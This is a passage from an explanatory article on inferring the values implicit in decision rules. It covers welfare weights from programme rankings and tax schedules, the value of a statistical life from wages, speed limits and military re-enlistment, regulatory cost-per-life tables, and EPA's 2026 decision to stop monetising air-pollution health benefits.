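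The outcome weights measure how far the programme's values differ from the family's own. Families choose how to spend the transfer, and the model's value for the transfer already includes the benefit they see in those choices. A weight of zero on sick days would therefore mean that the programme agrees with parents about them, not that it treats them as harmless. For the same reason, dividing 0.48 by 6.07 does not show that a missed school day counts as much as an 8% fall in consumption. The weights can be read directly as exchange rates only for outcomes that people don't choose, such as an immune response to a vaccine.

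Björkegren and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the programme simply deferred to families' choices. The residents they surveyed didn't want the programme to defer either. These residents valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and more than the ranking implies.

### Missing data that looks like a value

The method treats any effect the auditor leaves out as zero or worth nothing, which can change the main result. When Björkegren and colleagues left out consumption, the estimates moved back close to the raw ranking, in which indigenous households look strongly favoured. The model no longer included the greater gain that explained these households' position, so their position was attributed to the welfare weight instead.

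When characteristics are correlated, a preference for one can also appear as a preference for another. If a rule favours one race and the auditor doesn't include race, the preference may appear as one for the income level most common in that race. Including both race and income can make both estimates imprecise. A preference for certain people can also appear as a preference for certain outcomes. Suppose officials favour needy families, and needy families spend more of any grant on food. If the auditor's list of characteristics measures need poorly, the estimates may imply that officials value food consumption and weigh everyone equally. Björkegren and colleagues recommend including any characteristic that might matter to the rule, particularly those that raise a concern about bias, and reporting how the results change with the list.

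The method also recovers the values that fit the *auditor's* estimates of the gains, so officials who expected different gains may hold different values from the ones it recovers. They can look at the results and change the rule, much as a judge could after seeing how past marginal cases turned out.

Estimating the gains well usually requires a randomised trial, or at least a pilot. Evidence from similar programmes or from data without random assignment can be used instead, but is easier to get wrong. When software does the ranking, the trial is likely to be the main obstacle, because an auditor with access to the program can have it rank as many applicants as necessary. Simulations by Björkegren and colleagues suggest that more rankings make the estimated weights much more precise, provided that the trial is large enough. Auditing a system that ranks people for its owner's benefit requires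 a different first stage. An employer, for example, typically wants the applicants who will perform best, whether or not the job improves their performance, so the auditor would use predicted performance instead of gains.

### Many objectives can fit the same behaviour

Other fields have studied this problem more generally. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews methods that take a decision as given and work out which goals or constraints would make it the best one. Often, many different goals would make the same decision best.

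Suppose a charity has 100 staff hours a day, a meal and a lesson each take one hour, and the kitchen can make at most 80 meals. The charity provides 80 meals and 20 lessons. This is the best plan if it values a meal at least as much as a lesson, so the plan doesn't reveal whether it values a meal at one lesson, five or 500. Seeing the same plan every day for ten years would not narrow the range. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives the general result for problems with linear goals and limits. When the best plan is a single corner of the set of possible plans, a cone of objectives fits it, and repeated observations of the same decision can't shrink the cone.

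Seeing the charity choose under different conditions would narrow the range of possible values for a meal. If each meal took two hours and the charity still spent all its time on meals, a meal would have to be worth at least two lessons. If it switched to lessons when meals took three hours, a meal would be worth at most three lessons. The 7,767 households in PROGRESA's ranking provide many such comparisons because they differ in both their characteristics and their gains. The rest of the narrowing comes from the assumptions about errors and excluded characteristics.

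Some methods return one number anyway, often by choosing the objective closest to an earlier estimate. If the charity's auditor started with a guess of five lessons per meal, such a method would return five, because five already fits the plan. The audit would appear to confirm the guess without having tested it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour over a series of steps, has the same difficulty. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds on work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and lists three sources of it. A reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward changes no decision, as with the costs in Elkan's table. Two rewards that differ in substance may also both make the observed behaviour optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement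 Learning* (2024) adds that several rewards typically fit even unlimited data, but that this often doesn't matter because they may all lead to the same outcome in a given use. An auditor can also use a range of weights. If every set of weights that fits a ranking gives one group less than half the weight of another, the auditor can report that without choosing among the sets.

### Welfare weights in a tax schedule

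Economists have long inferred welfare weights from income taxes, which also treat people differently. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, does so for the United States, using all federal income tax returns from 2012. In PROGRESA, the cost of helping each household was nearly the same and the gains varied, whereas a dollar of tax cuts is worth a dollar to whoever gets it, but its cost varies because people change how much they earn.

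Suppose the government cuts taxes by $1 for people near a given income. Some may work less to qualify and others more, so the cut may cost the treasury more or less than $1. If the tax schedule is the best one available, the last dollar of public money must do equal good at every income, because otherwise the government could do better by moving money from one group to another. The welfare weight on each group must then be proportional to the cost of giving it $1.

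Hendren estimates that giving $1 through the income tax schedule costs the government about $1.15 for the lowest earners and $0.65 for the highest. The schedule therefore fits a government that values $1 for the poorest as much as about $1.77 for the richest. Only the ratio has meaning, and it is larger if earnings respond more strongly to taxes.

He uses the weights as prices that show what it costs to move money between groups through the tax system. This use doesn't require anyone to hold the weights as values. He also warns that they change as taxes change. Estimates for France put the weight at the top close to zero.

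Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, doubt that such weights reveal what the public wants. They find that from 1987 to 2010 American tax rates on high earners were much lower than standard theory recommends. So either the tax schedule doesn't reflect the public's values, or people think taxes discourage earning far more than economists do, or the public cares more about extra income for the rich than economists usually assume. In a calculation they cite from Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, a top rate of 42.5% is optimal both if high earners count for almost nothing and their income responds very strongly to tax, with an elasticity of 0.9, and if the elasticity is 0.25 and an extra dollar for a high earner counts for 72 cents.

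Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that people believe in such a strong response. Polls suggest the first explanation is right, since a large majority of Americans say high earners should pay more and only a minority think officials listen to the average citizen. But Lockwood and Weinzierl's survey suggested that such answers can depend on the information people receive beforehand, so they leave the question open. The estimated cost of unequal growth since 1980 also depends on which year's tax policy is used to infer the weights. It is three times as large with weights from before the 1986 reform as with weights from after it.

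## Putting the rate in money with the value of a statistical life

When one of the harms in an implied rate is death, an auditor can convert the rate into dollars and compare it with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Most VSL estimates come from wages. Suppose a job pays $1,200 a year more than an otherwise identical one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. If 10,000 people take the job, they earn an extra $12 million a year in total and on average one more of them dies, so the implied VSL is $12 million.

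### The wage regression

Real jobs never differ only in risk, so economists estimate the extra pay statistically. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, writes the basic equation as

wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error,

where the other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. Most studies use the logarithm of the wage, so β₁ gives the proportional rise in pay for each extra unit of risk. If the fatality rate counts deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year,

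VSL = β₁ × average hourly wage × 2,000 hours × 100,000.

With an average wage of $30 and a β₁ of 0.002, each extra death per 100,000 workers raises pay by six cents an hour, or $120 a year, and the VSL is again $12 million. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, put the average risk in American private industry at about four deaths per 100,000 workers a year. At that VSL, the average worker's total risk premium would be about $480 a year. Economists have to separate this premium from all other causes of differences in pay, so small flaws in the data can change the estimated VSL substantially.

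Some of those flaws come from differences between workers that surveys don't record. A worker who is good at staying safe may earn more in a dangerous job, which makes risk look better paid than it is. A worker who is more productive in general may give up some pay for a safer job, which makes risk look worse paid. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, by Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues, followed the same workers over time and found that ignoring such differences makes the VSL too high. A related paper by Kniesner and colleagues corrected for several problems at once and estimated a VSL of about $6 million to $10 million, though the range in the version published in 2012 starts at $4 million. Following workers over time doesn't remove differences between workplaces, such as noise or heat, that tend to come with danger.

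Measurement error usually lowers the estimate. Early studies often assigned everyone in an industry the same risk, although the death rate in mining is 0.5 per 100,000 for clerical workers and about 15 per 100,000 for the industry as a whole. Many newer studies use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government count of deaths at work, to calculate a separate risk for each of 720 combinations of industry and occupation. *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (Lee and Taylor, 2019) uses randomly assigned government inspections, which change a plant's risk for reasons unrelated to its workers. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) reports the resulting estimates as $8.5 million to $10.6 million in 2019 dollars.

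Workers can also demand extra pay only for risks they know about and are free to refuse. If they take dangerous jobs because they have no alternative, the pay premium understates what safety is worth to them. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post that draws on the economist Peter Dorman's work, denies that there is evidence of such a premium. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that the theory assumes full employment, while real labour markets usually have more workers than jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi reply that only the marginal worker needs to understand the risk, and that chemical workers' estimates matched their industry's injury rate. Their evidence on workers' beliefs dates mostly from 1979 and 1984. *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life* (Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi,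 2025) rejects a related objection about employers' power over wages.

### Selective publication

Journals and authors tend to favour estimates that are positive and statistically significant. An imprecise study meets both criteria only if its estimate is large, so the published average is too high. To correct for this, researchers measure how much estimates rise with their margins of error and use that relationship to predict the estimate from a perfectly precise study. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that the correction cuts the average wage-based VSL by 70% to 80%. Viscusi puts their corrected figure at $1.1 million.

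He then repeated the exercise with every estimate in 68 studies instead of one from each. The table gives his results in 2015 dollars, with a separate column for studies that used the census of workplace deaths.

| Estimates included | Average before correction | Corrected | Corrected, census data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 | $12.0 million | $8.1 million | $11.4 million |
| One preferred estimate per study | $12.2 million | $3.5 million | $4.4 million |

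Viscusi argues that choosing a favourite estimate causes most of the bias, because authors prefer numbers that resemble earlier ones, and concludes that the values used by American agencies are sound. He is right that the larger set of 1,025 estimates throws away less information, but it contains an average of 15 versions per study and only those that authors chose to report. Even among American estimates based on the census, the middle half ranges from $7.2 million to $16.8 million. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that taking the median of such different results creates an illusion of consensus.

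Selective publication also inflates the VSL in studies that ask people directly. Masterman and Viscusi estimate that it accounts for about 90% of the average VSL in published surveys.

### Speed limits

American speed limits are the closest precedent for auditing a threshold, because a public body chose the rule. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates only, and 40 states did so. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated how many hours of travel the higher limit saved for each extra death.

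Ashenfelter and Greenstone couldn't compare speeds with deaths directly. Drivers slow down in snow or around roadworks, so speeds are lower when conditions are dangerous, and speeds and deaths are almost unrelated in the raw data. They used the change in the law instead. They had reliable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit and for seven that kept it. Within each state, they compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit could not rise in 1987.

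The higher limit raised speeds by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and the death rate by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. Valued at the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $3.1 million in 2025 dollars. The 125,000 hours is a marginal rate, like the one implied by cases at a decision cutoff, whereas drivers had been spending an average of nearly 1.2 million hours on these roads for every death.

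The $1.54 million is an upper bound on the VSL of the states that raised the limit. Each state could accept or refuse the higher limit, and a state that valued a life more than the hours saved per death should have refused. A state that accepted 125,000 hours per death might also have accepted 60,000. In a 2002 version of the study, Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate the VSL itself from the states' choices. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

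The inference assumes that lawmakers knew the trade-off and acted as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend both assumptions in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). They point to a widely read National Research Council report on speeds and deaths, and note that no state reversed its decision. This is decent evidence that lawmakers knew about the deaths, but weaker evidence of what drivers wanted, since a state can keep an unpopular rule for many reasons. The estimate also depends on how much drivers value their time. If they value an hour on the road at half their wage, the upper bound falls to $770,000.

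The estimates for single states were much less stable than the average, ranging from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Only three of the 21 were statistically significant, and a test could not rule out that every state had made the same trade-off. The average was $1.14 million for all 21 states but $2.31 million for those three. An auditor who checks many algorithms and publishes only the striking rates would exaggerate in the same way.

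Vox compared the speed-limit result with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s VSL, then $7.4 million, and concluded that the higher limits were a large net loss. Either drivers put a lower price on risk than the agency did, or lawmakers misjudged what drivers wanted. An earlier study, *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, found that saving a life with the old limit cost much more on rural interstates than on other roads, so a single limit implied different prices for a life on different roads.

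### Soldiers deciding whether to stay

Greenberg, Greenstone, Stephen Ryan and Michael Yankovich studied 430,000 American soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and could re-enlist. The army offered non-negotiable bonuses that varied by occupation and often changed suddenly. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also changed the risks sharply. An infantryman's chance of dying over four years rose from 3.5 in 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 1,000 in 2007. Soldiers also had good information about the danger, which is rare in civilian studies.

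An extra $1,000 in bonus raised the re-enlistment rate by about 0.46 percentage points, and one extra death per 1,000 soldiers over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points. A bonus of about $565 therefore offset an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of about $565,000. The average across the models was generally between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars, less than a tenth of typical civilian estimates.

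The VSL also varied widely within the army. For men in combat jobs it was $180,000 when the four-year risk was 1 in 1,000, $370,000 at 8 in 1,000 and about $2 million at 24 in 1,000. For men in other jobs it was $2.8 million at 8 in 1,000, more than seven times the figure for combat soldiers facing the same risk. People who mind danger less seem to choose more dangerous work, and each further increase in risk takes more money to offset.

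The researchers could not separate the risk of death from the risk of injury, because the two rose and fell together. Some soldiers may also have wanted to see combat, which would lower the estimate. *Economic Cost of Conscription* examines how young men responded to the Vietnam draft and reports an upper bound of $7 million to $12 million. The gap between the two estimates is plausible, since an upper bound can be far above the true value and many of the men facing the draft would never have volunteered. Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi (2024), in *The Military VSL*, base their proposed standard value for the Defense Department on the wider economics literature.

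### Current official values

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its figures on 10 March 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central VSL of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, effective from 20 March 2026. Its value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

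HHS starts from the midpoint of a review published in 2016, $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, and adds about 55% for inflation and income growth, so these increases don't come from new evidence about what people will pay. Federal agencies had long agreed on using VSLs this way, but The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) reports that this consensus is under strain. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of air pollution rules.

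A VSL is the same for a death at 25 as for a death at 90. HHS also publishes a value per year of life, calculated by dividing the VSL by the discounted remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old. That person can expect 40.7 more years, which are worth 23.1 years today if each future year counts 3% less than the one before. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000 per year. The figure is $1.03 million at a discount rate of 7% and would be about $346,000 without discounting.

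Viscusi (2026) estimates the value of a statistical life year both directly from wages and by dividing the value of a statistical life. The paper reports $600,000 to $800,000 per life year at a 3% discount rate, and more than double that at 10% (abstract in Solum 2026, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*).

A constant value per year is still a simplification. Aldy and Viscusi, in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, found that the VSL rose from $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24 to $9.7 million at ages 35 to 44, then fell to $3.4 million at ages 55 to 62. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, and returned to one value for all ages. The commission objected that the evidence was thin and that the value would halve on someone's 18th birthday (Federal Register,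 2026).

### Converting a cutoff into dollars

Suppose a hospital alert fires when a patient's risk of death reaches 2% and prompts extra care that costs $2,000 and cuts that risk by a quarter. At the cutoff, the care lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Treating 200 such patients costs $400,000 and prevents one death, so the cutoff implies spending $400,000 per death averted.

For comparison, take a VSL of $11.7 million, which is lower than both current official figures and so gives the hospital some benefit of the doubt. Using the earlier formula, t × e × L = C, with the VSL as the loss L,

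t = $2,000 / (0.25 × $11.7 million) ≈ 0.07%.

The hospital's 2% cutoff is about 29 times as high. It could still be right if each alert has other costs that nobody has written down. At the cutoff, the care is worth 0.005 × $11.7 million, or $58,500, so those costs would have to be about $56,500 per alert. The table shows how both results change with the VSL.

| VSL | Source | Cutoff that fits a $2,000 cost | Hidden cost per alert that would justify 2% |
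|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | Soldiers, top of the range | 0.89% | $2,500 |
| $3.1 million | Speed limits, upper bound | 0.26% | $13,500 |
| $6.6 million | HHS, low | 0.12% | $31,000 |
| $11.7 million | Example above | 0.07% | $56,500 |
| $14.1 million | HHS, central | 0.06% | $68,500 |
| $21.5 million | HHS, high | 0.04% | $105,500 |

Either the hospital sets a low price on life or the $2,000 leaves out some harm or expense, and the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell which. The extra care might cause complications, or other patients might be harmed while nurses are busy with this one. If the missing harm were all deaths, every 1,000 alerts at the cutoff would have to cause about 4.8 deaths while preventing five. The hospital could look for harm on that scale in its own records. Otherwise, the missing money or staff time would have to be very large. Each extra $1,000 per alert that the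 hospital can document raises the implied price of a death averted by $200,000.

At HHS's value of $611,000 per year of life, $400,000 buys about eight months. The cutoff is consistent with that value if the patients who trigger the alert are so ill that preventing a death gives them only eight more months on average. The designers may also have underestimated the treatment's effect. A hospital that accepted the $11.7 million VSL but thought the care cut the risk by less than 1%, instead of 25%, would have chosen roughly the same cutoff.

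### Risks people accept and risks others impose

The VSL is estimated from small changes in risk, but the alert lowers the risk of a patient at the cutoff by 0.5 percentage points, which is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 change in the wage example. Few patients could pay $58,500 for that reduction, even if they had willingly given up $1,200 a year for a safer job. But a hospital sets its cutoff before it knows who will need the care. If one patient in 100 is at the cutoff at some point, the alert lowers the average patient's risk by 1 in 20,000, which is worth $585 at the same VSL. This is similar to the choices that wage studies measure. A VSL is therefore better suited to judging a general rule than to deciding whether to treat someone whose risk is already known.

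Consent is a harder problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job for an extra $1,200 has agreed to the risk and been paid for it, but a pedestrian neither agrees nor is paid when a carmaker raises the collision probability at which its cars brake automatically. The argument for using the VSL anyway is that it measures what safety is worth to the person at risk, whose loss doesn't depend on who caused the danger. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* gives the usual reasoning, which is that a rational person should accept about as much money to bear a small risk as they would pay to avoid it, although the two amounts can differ in practice.

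Selection weakens this argument because wage studies give weight to people who chose risky work, and the army results suggest that such people can put a much lower price on risk than others do. The pedestrians also include people who would have refused such work. The manner of death can affect the VSL too. Kniesner and Viscusi cite estimates that suffering before death accounts for 6% to 25% of the VSL, depending on the type of injury, and that workers' pay for the risk of violent death differs from their pay for other fatal risks.

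Comparing the implied price with a VSL, even one estimated from the pedestrians themselves, would test only whether the total gains exceed the total losses. If the carmaker keeps the savings from smoother braking and the pedestrians bear the risk, the rule can pass the test while leaving every pedestrian worse off. Speed limits are an easier case, because most drivers who save time on a faster road also share its danger. When a company imposes risks on others, an implied price far below the VSL is a warning sign, but a price above it doesn't make the rule acceptable.

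### How income changes the answer

Richer people can afford to pay more for safety, so the VSL rises with income, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Kniesner and Viscusi report that in some studies a 10% rise in income raises the American VSL by 5% to 7%, and in others by 14% or more. HHS assumes the VSL rises by 10%.

If the hospital used each patient's own VSL under the HHS assumption, someone with half the average income would have a VSL of $5.85 million instead of $11.7 million. The cutoff for that patient would be 0.14% instead of 0.07%, so they would have to face twice the risk to get the same care. American agencies generally avoid this by using one national value. A single VSL gives a dollar of benefit to that patient twice the welfare weight of a dollar of benefit to the average patient.

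Whether a single VSL helps poorer people depends on who pays. Suppose a safety rule costs $800 per person and lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. At a VSL of $11.7 million, the benefit is $1,170 per person, so the rule passes. Someone whose own VSL is $5.85 million values the same protection at $585. That person gains if taxpayers or the company cover the cost, but loses $215 if the product's price rises to cover it. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) propose interim values for the World Health Organization and say that analysts should also report how benefits and costs fall on different groups.

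The differences across countries are larger. Under the HHS assumption, a company selling the alert in a country with a fifth of American income could justify a cutoff five times as high if the care cost the same. The official value also rises over time with incomes and prices. The Department of Transportation's value is 56% higher than it was for 2012, so a cutoff that matched it then would now have to be about a third lower, unless the cost of care had risen too.

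## The price of a life implied by regulations and statutes

Since 1981, American agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule before issuing it, in a regulatory impact analysis. These analyses are the oldest routine audits of the price that public decisions put on a life. Economists and lawyers have argued for 40 years over how to read them. In January 2026, EPA stopped doing part of the calculation.

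Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces cost-benefit analysis of regulations to an order by President Carter. President Reagan's 1981 order required an analysis for any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and told agencies not to regulate unless the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton kept the system in 1993 but told agencies to consider fairness and effects that are hard to quantify. Courts don't enforce these orders, so only the president can hold an agency to them.

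### Stated prices and implied prices

For a rule on air pollution, the analysis goes roughly as follows.

1. Describe the problem that the market leaves unsolved, such as smoke that harms people who have no say in producing it.
2. Forecast what would happen without the rule, and list alternatives to it.
3. Estimate what each alternative would cost.
4. Estimate how much pollution each would remove, how much cleaner the air would be where people live, and how many deaths and illnesses that would prevent.
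5. Multiply the deaths by a VSL, add the other benefits, and subtract the costs.
6. Show how the answer changes with the uncertain inputs.

The VSL is an assumption introduced at step 5. An auditor can also leave it out and divide the rule's cost, minus any benefits other than lives saved, by the number of deaths prevented. The result is the cost per life saved that the finished rule implies.

In 2024 the EPA lowered its limit on the annual average concentration of fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Resources for the Future, a research institute, quotes the agency's estimates for 2032: up to 4,500 premature deaths prevented, up to $46 billion in net health benefits, and up to $77 of benefit for each dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 per death prevented, which is about a hundredth of the official value of a statistical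 life (VSL).

The figure of $130,000 per life correctly describes the rule, but it isn't evidence of how the people who wrote the rule value a life. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards.

Even when an agency weighs costs, the average cost per life saved is the wrong number for inferring the price it puts on a life, for the same reason that the average success rate was wrong for police searches. Suppose an agency considers three versions of a rule and picks the medium one.

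| Version | Annual cost | Deaths prevented | Average cost per death prevented | Cost of each extra death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $100 million | 50 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Medium | $300 million | 60 | $5 million | $20 million |
| Strict | $700 million | 65 | $10.8 million | $80 million |

The agency paid $20 million for each death prevented beyond the mild version and refused to pay $80 million for each one beyond the medium version, so its implied price of a life is between the two. But an auditor who has only the finished rule would report $5 million.

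### Break-even analysis

Sometimes nobody can estimate a rule's benefits. Security agencies, for example, can estimate the cost of a new airport check but not how many attacks it will prevent. Analysts then calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. At a VSL of $14.1 million, a rule that costs $282 million a year breaks even if it prevents 20 deaths a year. Someone still has to judge whether 20 is plausible, but that's often easier than forecasting the number.

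The method also works when an agency can value only some of a rule's benefits. In 2024 EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal plants. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, the agency expected $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits between 2028 and 2037, against costs of $860 million. The rule broke even only if the effects EPA had not valued were worth another $430 million, or about as much as preventing 30 deaths over the ten years.

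### League tables

In 1986, John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published the best-known ranking of regulations by cost per life saved, in *A Review of the Record*. It covered 44 rules, including some that agencies had only proposed or had rejected. The cheapest saved lives for about $100,000 each, and the most expensive, a limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde, cost $72 billion per life. Later versions circulated widely, and Stephen Breyer used one in a book on regulation shortly before he joined the Supreme Court.

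*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tammy Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccines to smoke detectors to emission controls, and adjusted them where possible to a common definition of net cost per year of life saved, in 1993 dollars. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive cost more than $99 billion per year of life saved.

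| Measures | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| All 587 | $42,000 |
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| Federal Aviation Administration rules | $23,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules | $88,000 |
| EPA rules | $7.6 million |

In today's money, the overall median is a little over $90,000 per year of life saved, far below the $611,000 that the health department now uses. The median for toxic substances is about $6 million, ten times the department's figure. Taken at face value, these medians mean that the country was passing up cheap ways to save lives while paying for very expensive ones. Tengs and John Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calculated in 1996 that moving the same money to the cheapest measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year.

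### Heinzerling's criticism

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, checked where Morrall's numbers came from and argued in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) that the extreme figures resulted largely from his method.

Some of the most expensive rules had never taken effect. If an agency rejects a rule that would cost $50 million per life saved, that is evidence that its price for a life is below $50 million. An audit that lists the rule as an example of what the government spends reverses its meaning. Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later made the same complaint about the 60,000 lives. Most of the environmental measures in that calculation had never been carried out, so there was no money to reallocate.

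Morrall also discounted future lives at 10% a year, the rate that the budget office then applied to money. This hardly affects a rule on car brakes, which prevents deaths straight away, but a cancer caused by a chemical may take decades to appear. At 10%, a death prevented in 30 years counts as about a seventeenth of a death prevented now. For some rules he also replaced the agency's estimate of the risk with a much lower one. A ranking by lives saved leaves out everything else a rule does, such as preventing illnesses that don't kill or protecting rivers.

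The table shows how much these choices can matter, using a hypothetical rule that costs $100 million a year. Each year, the rule prevents non-fatal illness worth $40 million and 20 cancer deaths that would have occurred 30 years later.

| What the auditor does | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Counts everything, no discounting | $3 million |
| Leaves out non-fatal illness | $5 million |
| Also discounts lives at 3% | $12 million |
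| Discounts lives at 10% instead | $87 million |
| Also cuts the estimated risk by a factor of ten | $870 million |

Parts of this criticism have good answers. If analysts discount costs but not lives, any programme looks better when postponed by a year, because its cost shrinks and its benefit doesn't. Most economists therefore discount both, although that argument supports equal rates and does not justify one as high as 10%. In 2003, Morrall answered the complaint about unadopted rules with a new list of 76 final rules. The cost per life saved still varied enormously, and was still much higher for rules against cancer than for safety rules.

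The spread is real, but its size depends heavily on the method, and the entries at the top of the list are the least reliable. They involve long delays and small estimated risks, so the calculation divides by a very small number of lives, and a small error in that number changes the result greatly. An auditor of algorithms would have the same problem with a rare harm. Any published rate should therefore come with the discount rate used and a list of the harms it leaves out.

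### EPA stops valuing lives saved from soot and smog

In January 2026 EPA issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which many power plants use. These gases help form ozone, the main component of smog, and fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across). EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) accompanied the proposed rule. The agency valued the health benefits at up to $670 million at that stage, according to Reilly (2026) in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. It gave no such figure for the final rule.

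EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains why the agency will stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling", though it will still report tons of emissions. The agency argues that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially as the air became cleaner and the remaining effects harder to measure. It objects most strongly to multiplying each ton of pollution by an average national benefit, because a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also doubts whether it should count gains in places that already meet the national limits.

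Critics described this as pricing a life at zero. Viscusi told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented" and would undermine the case for all health, safety and environmental rules. EPA's spokeswoman, Brigit Hirsch, replied that the agency can consider and value a health effect without monetising it. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

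Hirsch is right that harms can be weighed without putting dollars on them. Doctors do it every day, and EPA could report deaths and dollars side by side and let readers compare them. Arnold & Porter also point out that the law requires EPA to base turbine limits on the best proven technology, and that the agency did not set them by weighing health against cost. EPA tightened some of the limits at a cost of $19.4 million, which would be odd if it valued health at nothing.

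But the turbine analysis doesn't report deaths either. As Health Policy Watch noted, it contains no analysis of health benefits. It describes the diseases the pollution can cause and gives the amount of pollution in tons. Its only dollar total is the net cost to industry, which does count the health effects as zero.

EPA's tables omit emissions after 2032, although they count fuel savings over each turbine's full 30-year life. The rule tightens limits for some turbines and loosens them for large, efficient ones that run at 45% of capacity or less. At a 3% discount rate, the looser limits save between $53 million and $106 million, so EPA concludes that the rule saves money overall. EPA also expects total emissions to be 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032 than without the rule.

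On the agency's assumptions, each turbine under the looser limit saves its owner about $26 million over its life and emits about 118 extra tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 3,500 tons in total. At the health department's VSL of $14.1 million, $26 million is equivalent to 1.8 deaths. The looser limit is therefore worthwhile only if the extra pollution causes less than about one death per 1,900 tons, or one per 1,250 tons if later deaths are discounted at 3%, as the fuel savings were. An estimate of deaths per ton, with a range, would show whether the limit meets this condition or whether the evidence is too uncertain to tell. Such an estimate doesn't require putting a dollar value on deaths, but EPA did not publish one.

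### The rebuttal by Hubbell and Krupnick

Later that month, Bryan Hubbell, who once led EPA's work on estimating the benefits of clean air, and Alan Krupnick responded to the agency's reasons, writing for Resources for the Future. They reject the claim that the old analyses hid uncertainty. EPA's software has long produced a range as well as a central estimate. For deaths from fine particles, the agency gave separate estimates from two major studies and warned readers not to average them. In the 2000s it also surveyed experts about the link between particles and death and used their answers in dozens of analyses.

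They also accuse EPA of a double standard, since costs are uncertain too. Companies often find cheaper ways to comply than anyone predicted, yet the turbine analysis has six lines on cost uncertainty and still reports costs in dollars.

On clean areas, Hubbell and Krupnick reply that a legal limit is a policy choice and does not mark the point where harm stops. The EPA's 2024 soot rule cites evidence that the risk of death rises in a straight line with exposure, with no safe threshold, although the agency is less certain of this below about 8 micrograms per cubic meter. Some recent studies find a steeper rise at low levels.

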